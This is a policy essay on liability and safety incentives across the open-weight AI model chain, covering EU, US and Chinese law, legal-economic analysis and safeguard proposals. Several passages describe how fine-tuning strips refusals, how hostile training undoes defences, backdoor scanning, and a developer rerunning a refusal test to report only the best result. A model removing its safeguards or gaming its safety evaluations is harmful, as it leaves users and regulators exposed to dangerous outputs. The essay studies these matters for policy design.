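The EU changed the Act in July 2026, mainly by delaying the high-risk rules. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An independent guide to the amendments, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists eleven changes, and none of them alters Article 25 or the basic duties on providers of general-purpose models.

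From 2 December 2026, one of the amendments bans anyone from marketing an AI system for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems made for other purposes if they can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover.

This rule has no compute threshold. The explanatory part of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists data cleaning, refusal training and filters among the possible safeguards, and says providers should respond when people get around them. A reasonable response depends partly on how the provider distributes the system, including whether the release is open source.

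Under the text, safeguards should withstand foreseeable attempts at circumvention "without significant technical modification". This suggests that a publisher's safeguards need not withstand every attempt to retrain its model. If someone retrains the model and markets an image generator with no safeguards, the ban applies to that person's system. It is unclear whether a few minutes of work with a free tool would count as a significant modification.

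### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The Commission's guidelines apply only to the AI Act. A fine-tuner who stays below a third of the original compute gets no protection from them if an injured person sues. For products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026, many of these claims will fall under the 2024 Product Liability Directive.

Under the directive, a manufacturer must compensate people for certain harms from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The directive expressly counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or over the internet. It excludes mere information, so a court might have to decide whether a bare file of weights is software, although a finished application such as the email assistant clearly is.

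Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market also counts as a manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no other test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates a hazard or increases the risk. The test depends on the effect of the change rather than the amount of computing used, so fine-tuning on 10 million tokens could be enough.

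The requirement that the manufacturer did not foresee the change fits open weights awkwardly. Publishers release these models so that people can change them, and careful publishers assess what might happen when they do. A fine-tuner could argue that a modification was not substantial because the publisher had foreseen it. If courts accepted this argument, a thorough risk assessment could leave the publisher with more responsibility than a superficial assessment would.

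The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. Suppose a publisher releases a model in 2027, a hobbyist fine-tunes it on medical conversations and shares the result for free, and a firm sells an email assistant built on the hobbyist's version. The assistant tells a patient to take ten times the correct dose, and the patient is badly hurt.

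| Party | Does the directive apply? | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Only if the free release was part of a commercial activity | The model was not defective when it was released |
| Hobbyist | Generally not | The work was free, open-source and non-commercial |
| Firm | Yes | The assistant was not defective, or did not cause the injury |

According to the directive's explanatory text, a manufacturer that builds non-commercial software into a commercial product can be liable for that software's defects, but the software's developer is not. The firm therefore has a strong reason to test the hobbyist's model before using it, while the hobbyist has much less reason to test it before uploading it.

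The publisher's liability is harder to predict, because a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its cloud service may be acting commercially even though it charges nothing for them. If both the publisher and the firm are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either, and the one who pays can try to recover a share from the other. If the hobbyist began selling the model, they could also become liable, but not for a defect in a part that the modification did not affect.

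The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and certain losses of private property and data. Only natural persons can claim. A clinic that loses business because its assistant is unreliable, or a person who loses money to fraud, has to rely on a contract or other law. The directive therefore gives developers a much stronger incentive to prevent accidents that injure people than most kinds of misuse.

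Patients can also sue for negligence under national law, and in principle they can sue the hobbyist too. They would have to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care.

### American state laws

The best-known American laws on AI safety apply to a small number of large developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks.

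SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training, but the law covers only developers that use that much computing themselves. A start-up that makes a small change to someone else's very large model is therefore not covered. The 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example used about 1/140 of that computing, so it would not create duties under SB 53 for its publisher or for anyone who fine-tunes it.

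As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The version the legislature passed in 2025 had also covered cheaper models trained to imitate a frontier model, if the computing cost exceeded $5 million.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, dealt with derivatives much more directly. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Their publishers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the original model and its derivatives from causing critical harms, such as mass casualties. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have become responsible as a developer only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

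SB 1047 would thus have kept responsibility with the publisher through almost every modification that people make. Supporters could argue that only the publisher had the money and knowledge to protect the model. But a publisher of open weights would have been responsible for changes made by strangers it couldn't control, and critics feared that companies would stop releasing such models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous.

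People injured by an AI product can still sue under state tort law. American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, which makes strict liability less certain than under the EU directive. A negligence claim avoids that problem, but the victim must show that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it.

### China's rules on public services

China regulates generative AI mainly when a company offers it to the public. Özcan and colleagues report that the country's 2023 Interim Measures apply to open and closed models alike. The measures focus on controlling content, protecting intellectual property and safeguarding users' rights, and less on testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour.

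A firm in China that offers the email assistant to the public would be responsible for what the assistant generates, whoever trained the model. The measures do not cover someone who develops a model without offering a service to the public in mainland China. This makes the last commercial link the main point of control, as under the EU's product liability rules, although the aims differ. A 2024 technical standard added a check on the publisher by directing services built on another company's model to use one registered with the authorities.

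### Liability for whoever can prevent harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. This often means placing liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That party will then pay for any precaution that costs less than the accidents it prevents.

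Suppose wrong doses from the email assistant would cause $50,000 of expected harm. The firm could prevent them with a $5,000 check on the drafts, the hobbyist with $20,000 of medical testing, or the publisher with $200,000 of retraining. Holding the firm liable would prevent the harm for $5,000. If the publisher alone were liable, it would rather pay the $50,000 than retrain, and the wrong doses would continue.

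The party that can prevent harm most cheaply depends on the safeguard. It is the publisher for filtering training data, usually the fine-tuner for comparing refusals before and after fine-tuning, and the redistributor for keeping the chat template. A rule that makes one party responsible for everything will therefore miss some cheap precautions.

The party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost may also lack the information it needs to do so. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed looking for the party best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of preventing them, and to act on that comparison. A hobbyist might be able to run a test for a few dollars but not know that a clinic will use the model. Williams and colleagues write that downstream developers may know too little about the original model to recognise a risk, and that publishers cannot predict every modification.

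Companies that trade with each other can offset a poor assignment of liability through the fees they agree on, as in Tsoy's game. An open-weight chain often has no contract that sets such fees, so the law's initial assignment of liability matters more.

A negligence rule can encourage several parties to take care at once. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a defendant is negligent if

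B < PL

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it and L the size of the loss. Strictly, PL should include only the risk that the precaution would remove. By this standard, the developer in the opening example who skipped $10,000 of testing was negligent, even though most of the $50,000 of expected harm would have fallen on others.

To apply the formula, a court must know how much a safeguard would have helped. Evidence about fine-tuning is often too noisy to show this, so a judge may look at common practice instead. If almost nobody tests derivatives, a defendant can claim to have been as careful as everyone else, although courts need not accept this excuse.

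### Causation, anonymity and parties unable to pay

To win, a victim normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's fault. To test this for the wrong dose, experts might put the same question to the original model, the derivative and the assistant. But they would need the exact files and settings, and a model whose output is partly random may not repeat the mistake. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of concrete harm from a downstream modification. They suggest the difficulty of proving a causal link may be one reason.

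The EU directive makes proof somewhat easier. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules help against a firm with test records and server logs, but a hobbyist who kept no records has little to disclose.

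Responsibility for misuse is even harder to assign. If a criminal could have used any of fifty unprotected models, each developer can argue that the crime would have happened without its model. The criminal's decision may also break the legal link between the developer and the victim, especially if the developer could not have foreseen it.

California's Supreme Court addressed a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* in 1980. The plaintiff could not identify which company had made the drug that injured her, so the court let her claim damages from manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. This worked because the companies had sold essentially the same drug. Open-weight models, however, differ in their abilities and safeguards, and a model's share of downloads is a poor measure of its share of crimes.

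Even a valid claim may bring little money. If D is the harm from an accident, p the chance that the victim finds the developer and wins, and W the most that the developer can pay, liability makes the developer bear a share of the harm equal to

α = p × min(D, W) / D

The table gives invented figures for an accident that does $1 million of harm.

| | Firm | Hobbyist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the victim finds it and wins | 50% | 10% |
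| Most it can pay | $5,000,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected payment per accident | $500,000 | $2,000 |
| Share of the harm it bears (α) | 0.5 | 0.002 |

A court could correct the firm's incentive by doubling the award against it, since half of $2 million is the full $1 million. Multiplying the award against the hobbyist by ten would achieve nothing, because the hobbyist would still have only $20,000. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Someone who is certain to lose everything in a large accident has no financial reason to keep it from getting larger.

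Anonymous accounts lower p. A platform may have an uploader's email address, but if the uploader used a false name and a foreign server, a lawsuit can cost more than it would recover. Suing a large publisher is more practical, which gives courts and victims a reason to look for fault with the publisher even if a later developer could have prevented the harm more cheaply.

Liability for the firm can still influence hobbyists indirectly. A firm that has to pay for its supplier's mistakes will prefer derivatives with good test results, and a hobbyist who wants people to use a model may then provide such results. This requires a firm with customers and money between the hobbyist and the victim, and there is no such firm when a criminal downloads the model and runs it at home.

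## Proposals for raising safeguard investment

A downstream developer may spend too little on safeguards because it does not know that fine-tuning has weakened its model's safeguards, cannot afford to check, or would bear little of the harm. It may also expect criminals to switch to another copy whatever it does, or believe that nobody could trace the model back to it. Most proposals for raising investment address only one or two of these causes.

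### Regulating publishers first

Williams and colleagues, who write mainly about the EU and the UK, would start with voluntary guidance for publishers and downstream developers. When governments do regulate publishers, the rules would require publishers to plan for how others might modify their models. Downstream developers would have duties only if some of them could still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

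Publishers are easier to regulate than downstream developers because there are fewer of them and they usually have more money and expertise. A regulator supervising every downstream developer would have to deal with thousands of hobbyists, academics and companies. Small firms would find the rules hardest to afford, and some might ignore them, doubting that anyone would check. There may also be too few specialists to write and review so many safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

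Williams and colleagues consider duties for publishers such as monitoring what people do to a model, vetting them before they modify it, and preventing very large modifications. These duties work only while the publisher controls access, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many of their proposals "would be impractical for open models". Alibaba, for example, can't vet the people who fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or revoke their access afterwards.

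Before release, a publisher can still test likely modifications, tell developers which ones are dangerous, and leave a safety margin for the changes it expects, though it can't foresee every change.

Rules that bind only publishers also leave a loophole, because a publisher barred from training a model on certain data could set up a subsidiary to fine-tune the model on that data. Williams and colleagues suggest that regulators might assign responsibility to whoever has economic control of the work. That would cover the subsidiary, but not an unrelated developer who did the same fine-tuning.

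Voluntary guidance mainly addresses lack of knowledge. Williams and colleagues would advise downstream developers to build on models that come with technical documentation and a way to report incidents, and to assess any modification they suspect has raised the risk. They would advise publishers to recommend suitable tests and number their versions clearly. Guidance costs governments little, and a court might later use it to judge whether a developer took reasonable care. But a developer who bears almost none of the harm has little reason to follow advice that costs money.

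A draft federal bill that the AI company Anthropic has shared with members of Congress also focuses on large developers. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the rules would cover a company only if it trained very large models and had either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's model would have no duties, so any protection against its modifications would have to come from the original model's publisher.

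### When downstream developers would have duties

Williams and colleagues sketch an approach in which a downstream developer could have duties only if the law already regulated the original model. The developer would then have duties if it had knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards, or if it had another reason to think that its modification could have created an unacceptable risk. Such reasons include a warning from the publisher, a large gain in ability in a high-risk field, and heavy use of computing power.

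A developer in this position would have to register with the authorities and explain what it had changed and what it intended to do with the model. It would also have to show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had dealt with the increase in risk, for instance by adding safeguards or keeping the model in a restricted environment. Williams and colleagues would consider an exemption if the publisher had shown that the original model could not pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards.

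This approach would leave out most ordinary developers. If the law regulated only models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a model the size of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would almost certainly be exempt. Neither bartowski nor the firm that sells the email assistant would have to register, even if the assistant gave patients dangerous doses. The proposal is better suited to severe misuse of the most capable models than to everyday accidents.

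Making duties depend on what a developer knows could also discourage testing. Suppose two developers fine-tune the same regulated model and both accidentally weaken its refusals. One spends $50 on a safety test, discovers the loss and has to register if it releases the model anyway. The other never tests, so it can say it did not know about the loss. A public warning from the original model's publisher would reduce this problem, because neither developer could then easily claim it had no reason for concern.

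Registration would do little about people who remove refusals under false names. It could still affect companies that remove refusals themselves and host the resulting models for paying customers, since a regulator can find and fine them.

### Testing modified versions before release

A publisher can modify its own model to find out how fragile the safeguards are. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with the software platform GitHub, includes a suggestion that publishers fine-tune a model to bring out its worst behaviour before releasing it. OpenAI's tests of hostile modifications of gpt-oss are an example. Workshop participants also suggested holding open models to a higher standard than closed ones, because publishers of open models have fewer ways to correct a mistake after release.

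Publishers could also test how ordinary fine-tuning accidentally weakens their models' safeguards. Suppose a publisher fine-tunes its model on 20 typical datasets, spending $300 on training and $200 on testing for each. For $10,000, it could tell thousands of developers which kinds of data most often weakened the model's refusals. If code turned out to be especially damaging, developers could test their coding models more thoroughly.

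Each developer would still have to test its own model, because it is hard to predict how much fine-tuning will damage safeguards. In the experiments by Seth and colleagues, training on code removed most of one model's refusals and barely changed another's. A safety margin can't make up for a loss as large as the first model's. Margins make more sense for dangerous abilities. If fine-tuning raises a model's score on a hazardous task by up to 10 points, and the publisher's limit is 50, it can decline to release any model that scores above 40.

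Casper and colleagues report that such tests still have no standard procedure. A defence that survives fine-tuning may fail when someone merges the model with another or deletes some of its weights, and results depend heavily on the settings testers choose. If regulators required one particular test, publishers might build superficial safeguards that passed it but failed other tests.

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) argue that a safety evaluation of the original model is weak evidence about the safety of its derivatives, citing experiments in which researchers cheaply removed a model's safety training. These experiments are good evidence about deliberate attacks but less relevant to derivatives in general. Moderate compression usually changes refusals only slightly, and some of the public fine-tunes that Han and Takahashi tested were safer than their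 parent models. An evaluation of the original therefore gives a reasonable first estimate of a compressed copy's safety, but a poor one for a heavily fine-tuned model.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

Downstream developers would have less to repair if safeguards survived modification. Publishers can pursue this by filtering the original training data, training the model to resist later changes, or trying to remove dangerous knowledge after training, which is called unlearning. Partnership on AI also mentions early-stage research on models that would stop working if someone tried to remove their safeguards.

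The evidence so far favours filtering. According to Casper and colleagues, designers of the other defences often report that their methods withstand thousands of steps of hostile training, but outside testers have generally undone them much sooner. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. An attacker might need little time or money to overcome even a defence that lasted thousands of steps.

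Filtering has a different weakness, which is that a model may still be able to use information it didn't learn in training. One model that had learned almost nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers supplied a relevant text. A model that can search the web might find such texts itself. Casper and colleagues point out that knowing a subject helps people search for information about it, so a model's ignorance may still offer some protection, but they know of no direct test of this in large models.

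Durable safeguards could make derivatives safer without making downstream developers spend more. Those developers might spend less, as the firms in Tsoy's game do when they start from a safer model. That would be a good result if the remaining safeguards were enough, so a regulator shouldn't judge this policy by whether downstream budgets grow.

Publishers pay for this research, but many of the people it protects will never be their customers. Casper and colleagues call the science of managing these risks a collective good. The argument for public funding is therefore stronger for this research than for tests that protect a company's own customers.

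### Releasing a model in stages

A publisher can offer a model through its own servers first and release the weights later if no serious problems appear. Until the release, it controls every copy, so it can watch how people use the model and correct faults. Partnership on AI recommends this approach especially for models with new and poorly understood abilities, such as acting directly in the real world.

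Özcan and colleagues propose that each step towards openness depend on evidence of safety. Most models could remain open, but publishers would give the weights of some very capable ones only to vetted researchers, much as UK Biobank does with medical data. Other researchers could experiment with these models in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Publishers would need staff and computers to run these systems for as long as people used them. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models might never be safe enough to release, which would leave most of the world without them.

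Toh and Jain propose that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, decide who may use which models. Models for teaching would be open, models for research and development would face increasingly strict controls, and the most capable models would not be available for public download. An assessor would consider a model's abilities, independence, field of use and declared purpose, and apply the strictest level of control that any of these indicated, so a developer couldn't avoid the controls by describing a very capable model as educational.

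Restricted downloads become less secure as more people receive the weights. If each recipient independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 50 recipients and 63% with 1,000. Vetting can lower each recipient's chance of leaking them, but a single leak is enough to end the restriction.

Releases by other publishers limit how much a delay can achieve. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. If a publisher withholds a model for a year and a rival releases an equal one after five months, the delay prevents misuse for only five months. Those months are still useful if banks and software companies use them to fix weaknesses.

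Staged release gives a downstream developer no new reason to invest in safeguards. Once the weights are public, the developer faces the same costs and bears the same share of the harm as it would without staging.

### Dividing the work along the chain

Partnership on AI assigns 15 safety measures to four groups. To curb sexual images made without a person's consent, for example, publishers would screen the training data, and both publishers and fine-tuners would add filters. Hubs would remove models built to make such images, and application developers would detect the images and let users report them.

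The guidance names one or more main actors for each measure and sometimes adds supporting ones. This table counts how often each group appears:

| Group | Measures as a main actor | Measures as a supporting actor |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers | 12 | 0 |
| Developers who modify models | 1 | 7 |
| Hubs and other hosts | 5 | 1 |
| Application developers | 6 | 1 |

People who modify models are main actors for only one measure, adding safeguards for a particular use, and they share that role with application developers. Yet their work is the most likely to weaken refusals. The counts give small and large tasks equal weight, but they suggest that the guidance leaves a gap in the middle of the chain. Partnership on AI writes that policymakers may need to pay closer attention to people who modify models as this group matures.

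Specifying who should do what takes little effort and could help counter the attitude Widder and Nafus found among AI engineers, who often thought safety work was someone else's job. But most of the measures are assigned to several actors, so each can still wait for the others to act. The guidance is also voluntary, so it relies on developers already wanting to follow it.

### Minimum standards at both ends

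Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's game of shared revenue supports minimum safety standards for both the publisher's model and the finished product. In that game, a weak standard for the product alone can lead the publisher to do less safety work. This problem doesn't arise in Tsoy's game, but moderate standards at both levels do no harm there. A regulator that doesn't know which game is more realistic therefore has some reason to prefer two standards to one.

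Standards force companies to invest in safeguards even if most of the harm would fall on others. Publishers must pay for testing and any extra safety work, and they may decide not to release some models. This loss could be large for open weights, because a publisher that gives its model away earns no fees to cover compliance.

A minimum standard also needs a reliable test. Suppose the law requires a model to refuse at least 90% of 400 harmful requests. A model that would refuse 88% of such requests in the long run has about a 12% chance of passing by luck. If its developer could run ten tests with different requests and report only the best result, the chance of passing would rise to about 73%. The regulator would need an independent tester, or at least a record of every attempt.

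These standards would work best against accidents if they covered both the publisher's official version and the product that customers buy. Hobbyists in between could keep experimenting, but a firm that used their models would have to bring its product up to the standard. This would still leave a gap for misuse, because a criminal can run a hobbyist's model without buying any product.

### Subsidies and shared repairs

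When a developer bears very little of the harm, subsidizing part of a safeguard's cost may not change its decision. The small developer in the earlier commons example would save itself 0.1 by spending 10 on a safeguard. A grant that covered half the cost would leave it paying 5 to save 0.1. The subsidy would have to exceed 9.9, or 99% of the cost, before a purely self-interested developer would invest. Free tests and ready-made repairs are therefore more promising than matching grants.

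Repairs that work for a whole family of derivatives suit public funding because the main expense comes only once. The funder would also have to make sure that people used the repairs. It could pay the few accounts that produce the most popular compressed files to add the repairs to those files, which would reach many users without the funder having to contact thousands of developers.

Özcan and colleagues call on public and philanthropic funders to support research into safeguards that survive open release. Hedlin wants the United States to make developing safer open-weight models a national priority, noting that most of the capable ones are Chinese. A safer parent model could improve many derivatives at once, but only if developers choose to build on it. If a government paid for a safe but mediocre model, almost everyone might continue to build on Qwen.

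Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes an incentive that requires no direct subsidy. American AI companies want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats. Under the proposal, companies that used the exemption would have to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The exemption would reward publishers for testing their models. Downstream developers would start from a better-tested model but would have no new incentive to test their own derivatives.

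The institute argues that Chinese models win mainly on price, and expects regular American releases to increase competition between the companies that host models. However, a fixed schedule could pressure evaluators to approve a model in time. Reduced competition between the largest companies could also seriously harm the public, unless the law limited the exemption to security work.

Subsidies can waste money on work that developers would have done anyway. For example, a large publisher that already tests its models would accept a grant for the same tests. Funders could reduce this waste by paying for what publishers tend to neglect, such as tests of modified versions and repairs to older models. Free repairs would achieve little, however, with people who want a model without refusals.

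### Duties for hubs

Hubs could require uploaders to name a model's parent and could check the answer by comparing the two models. Each check takes one comparison, whereas Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping a whole platform such as Hugging Face would take millions. If hubs checked declared parents without requiring an answer, dishonest uploaders would have a reason to leave the field blank.

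Publishers could help identify their models by embedding a hidden signature, or watermark, in the weights. However, common modifications such as fine-tuning, merging and quantization can make many current watermarks undetectable. Watermarks may therefore be more reliable for identifying unmodified copies than derivatives.

Verified labels would make it easier to warn people about a faulty parent model, enforce a licence or determine who caused an accident. They would also make developers slightly more likely to face the consequences of their choices. They would not show whether a derivative was safe, so some proposals add test results to the labels.

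If an automated safety test cost $50, testing all three million public models on Hugging Face would cost $150 million. Testing only the 1.5% that account for almost all downloads would cost about $2.25 million. The hub would have to repeat the tests when models changed, and more specialised tests would cost far more. Still, displaying each model's score would help developers who know nothing about its safety, and could reward the makers of safer models with more downloads.

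Hugging Face already hosts automated checks for technical vulnerabilities. Özcan and colleagues describe a tool called Guardian, which looks for problems such as hidden backdoors and has helped find vulnerabilities in thousands of models on the platform. Missing refusals are harder to judge, since a security researcher may have a good reason to want a model that answers dangerous questions.

Partnership on AI suggests that hubs could review the documentation and test results of some models before hosting them. It warns that reviews could slow developers who release frequent updates, and could make a hub more like a publisher than a neutral platform. If that made the hub legally responsible for the models it approved, the hub might reject anything unusual.

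Gated downloads are a weaker tool, since anyone with access can upload an ungated copy elsewhere. Partnership on AI notes that hubs can enforce their rules more effectively against registered uploaders than against people who only download. Ostrom's principles suggest that developers might accept such rules if they had a say in them, but people who want to share unsafe models can leave the hub.

### Small developers and the cost of compliance

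Even moderate requirements could put small developers out of business. A $10,000 evaluation adds 1% to the cost of a $1 million product, but makes a $300 fine-tune more than 30 times as expensive. If only large companies could afford to modify models, users would lose many of the specialised versions that make open weights useful, including some of the safest ones.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that exempting cheaper models still leaves publishers of any model above the cost cutoff with uncertain liability and no clear way to comply. Companies with closed models can comply more easily because they control every copy. A law that applied the same rules to open and closed models could therefore discourage open releases.

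Supporters of regulation can reply that duties need not be the same for everyone. Williams and colleagues' approach would exempt most fine-tuners, and a public body could provide basic tests for free. But a blanket exemption for hobbyists would also cover people who publish popular models that don't refuse requests, some of which have been downloaded around two million times. A rule that applied only once a model became popular would spare most small projects, but many people would already have copies by then.

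### Concentration of power and the burden of proof

AI Frontiers warns that keeping the best models closed would leave everyone dependent on a few companies, and calls the result "digital feudalism". With open weights, a hospital can keep patients' data on its own computers and examine how a model behaves. It can also continue to use the model if the publisher raises its prices or closes down.

The problem may be worse outside the richest countries. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had the chips that advanced AI needs. Almost half of the regions with these chips were in China or the United States. For countries that can't train a large model, adapting someone else's may be the only realistic alternative to renting access from abroad.

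These are strong arguments against broad restrictions, but many safeguards don't restrict access. AI Frontiers itself would accept a requirement for outside evaluation before the release of the most advanced models, if necessary. Publishers would share the findings with government institutes and record why they decided to release the model. Toh and Jain would likewise keep less capable models open. Most of the disagreement is about whether governments should ever block a release, and on what evidence.

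AI Frontiers argued in August 2025 that there was little evidence that open models had materially increased the risk of catastrophe. It therefore proposed allowing releases by default and restricting a model only when less burdensome measures could not control an unacceptable risk. A month earlier, Özcan and colleagues argued that the absence of a disaster does not show that models are safe, and that a government that waits for proof may be too late to recall the model. By mid-2026, open-weight models were only months behind closed ones in cyber capability, which leaves governments less time to gather evidence. That is a good reason to evaluate models early, but it doesn't prove that any particular open model is too dangerous to release.

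### Responsibility for those who control deployment

The founder of Drupal, an open-source program for running websites, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es) that people should answer for the decisions they control. A publisher controls training and release, a hub controls what it displays about a model's origin, and a product builder controls what the model can do. If an assistant can delete a customer's records without approval, the builder made that possible. Users would be responsible for deliberate misuse.

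He compares this to road safety, where manufacturers must meet vehicle standards, drivers must pass a test, and bars can lose their licences. Regulating only manufacturers would miss much of what causes accidents. This argument is persuasive for the email assistant because the firm, unlike Alibaba, can block any draft that contains an unusual dose or require a nurse to approve each message.

The argument for leaving safeguards to the people who control deployment is less persuasive if they cannot recognise the danger or have no reason to prevent it. A fine-tuner may not know what the publisher removed from the training data, and a criminal who runs a model at home has complete control over its deployment. For catastrophic misuse, the release may be the last time a responsible person has control.

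The essay on dri.es accepts this. Its author would let a government block a release if there were clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. By July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model was that dangerous, though he expected that one eventually would be.

Blocking a release in one country may only move it to another. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that China has proposed export controls that could limit foreign access to its most advanced models. The draft rules cover models that meet thresholds such as 10²⁶ training operations or two trillion parameters. Such rules could reduce the supply of new parent models but could not recall existing ones. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce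 the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

### Whether weights are the right thing to control

Gomes argues that restricting downloads addresses the wrong problem. Customers can also weaken a closed model's safeguards if its owner lets them fine-tune it, so closing the weights does not remove the underlying weakness. And people who can't get a model legally may turn to unofficial copies or foreign services that nobody supervises.

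His evidence that restrictions displace demand is mostly indirect. It includes the smuggling of advanced chips and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These cases show that people evade restrictions, but not how many would if a publisher withheld a model's weights. Toh and Jain add that the owner of a closed model can detect a harmful fine-tune and cut off the customer, which nobody can do with a downloaded copy.

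Gomes proposes building safeguards into the chips that run models. Special hardware could record large training runs, prevent unauthorised copies of the most capable models, and limit the performance of chips that failed to report on time. He concedes that older chips would stay in use for years, and that the plan would depend on the cooperation of a few manufacturers, especially Nvidia and TSMC.

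He objects that the EU's compute thresholds miss small modifications, which can do the most damage to safeguards. But the chips he proposes would have to record only training runs above a certain size, so they could also miss a short fine-tune. Lowering the threshold enough to catch it would mean recording a vast number of harmless jobs, which would put privacy at risk.

### Which causes the proposals address

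In this table, "partly" means that a proposal helps only indirectly, temporarily or with some developers.

| Proposal | Lack of knowledge | Cost | Small share of the loss | Futility against misuse | Untraceable ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| Publisher tests of modified versions | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Durable safeguards | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
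| Staged release | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Agreed roles along the chain | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Minimum standards for publishers and products | No | No | Yes, for companies | No | No |
| Duties for those who knowingly weaken safeguards | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Free tests and shared repairs | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Verified ancestry labels on hubs | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes |
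| Safety test results on hubs | Yes | Yes, if the hub pays | Partly | No | No |
| Gated downloads | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Safeguards in chips | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
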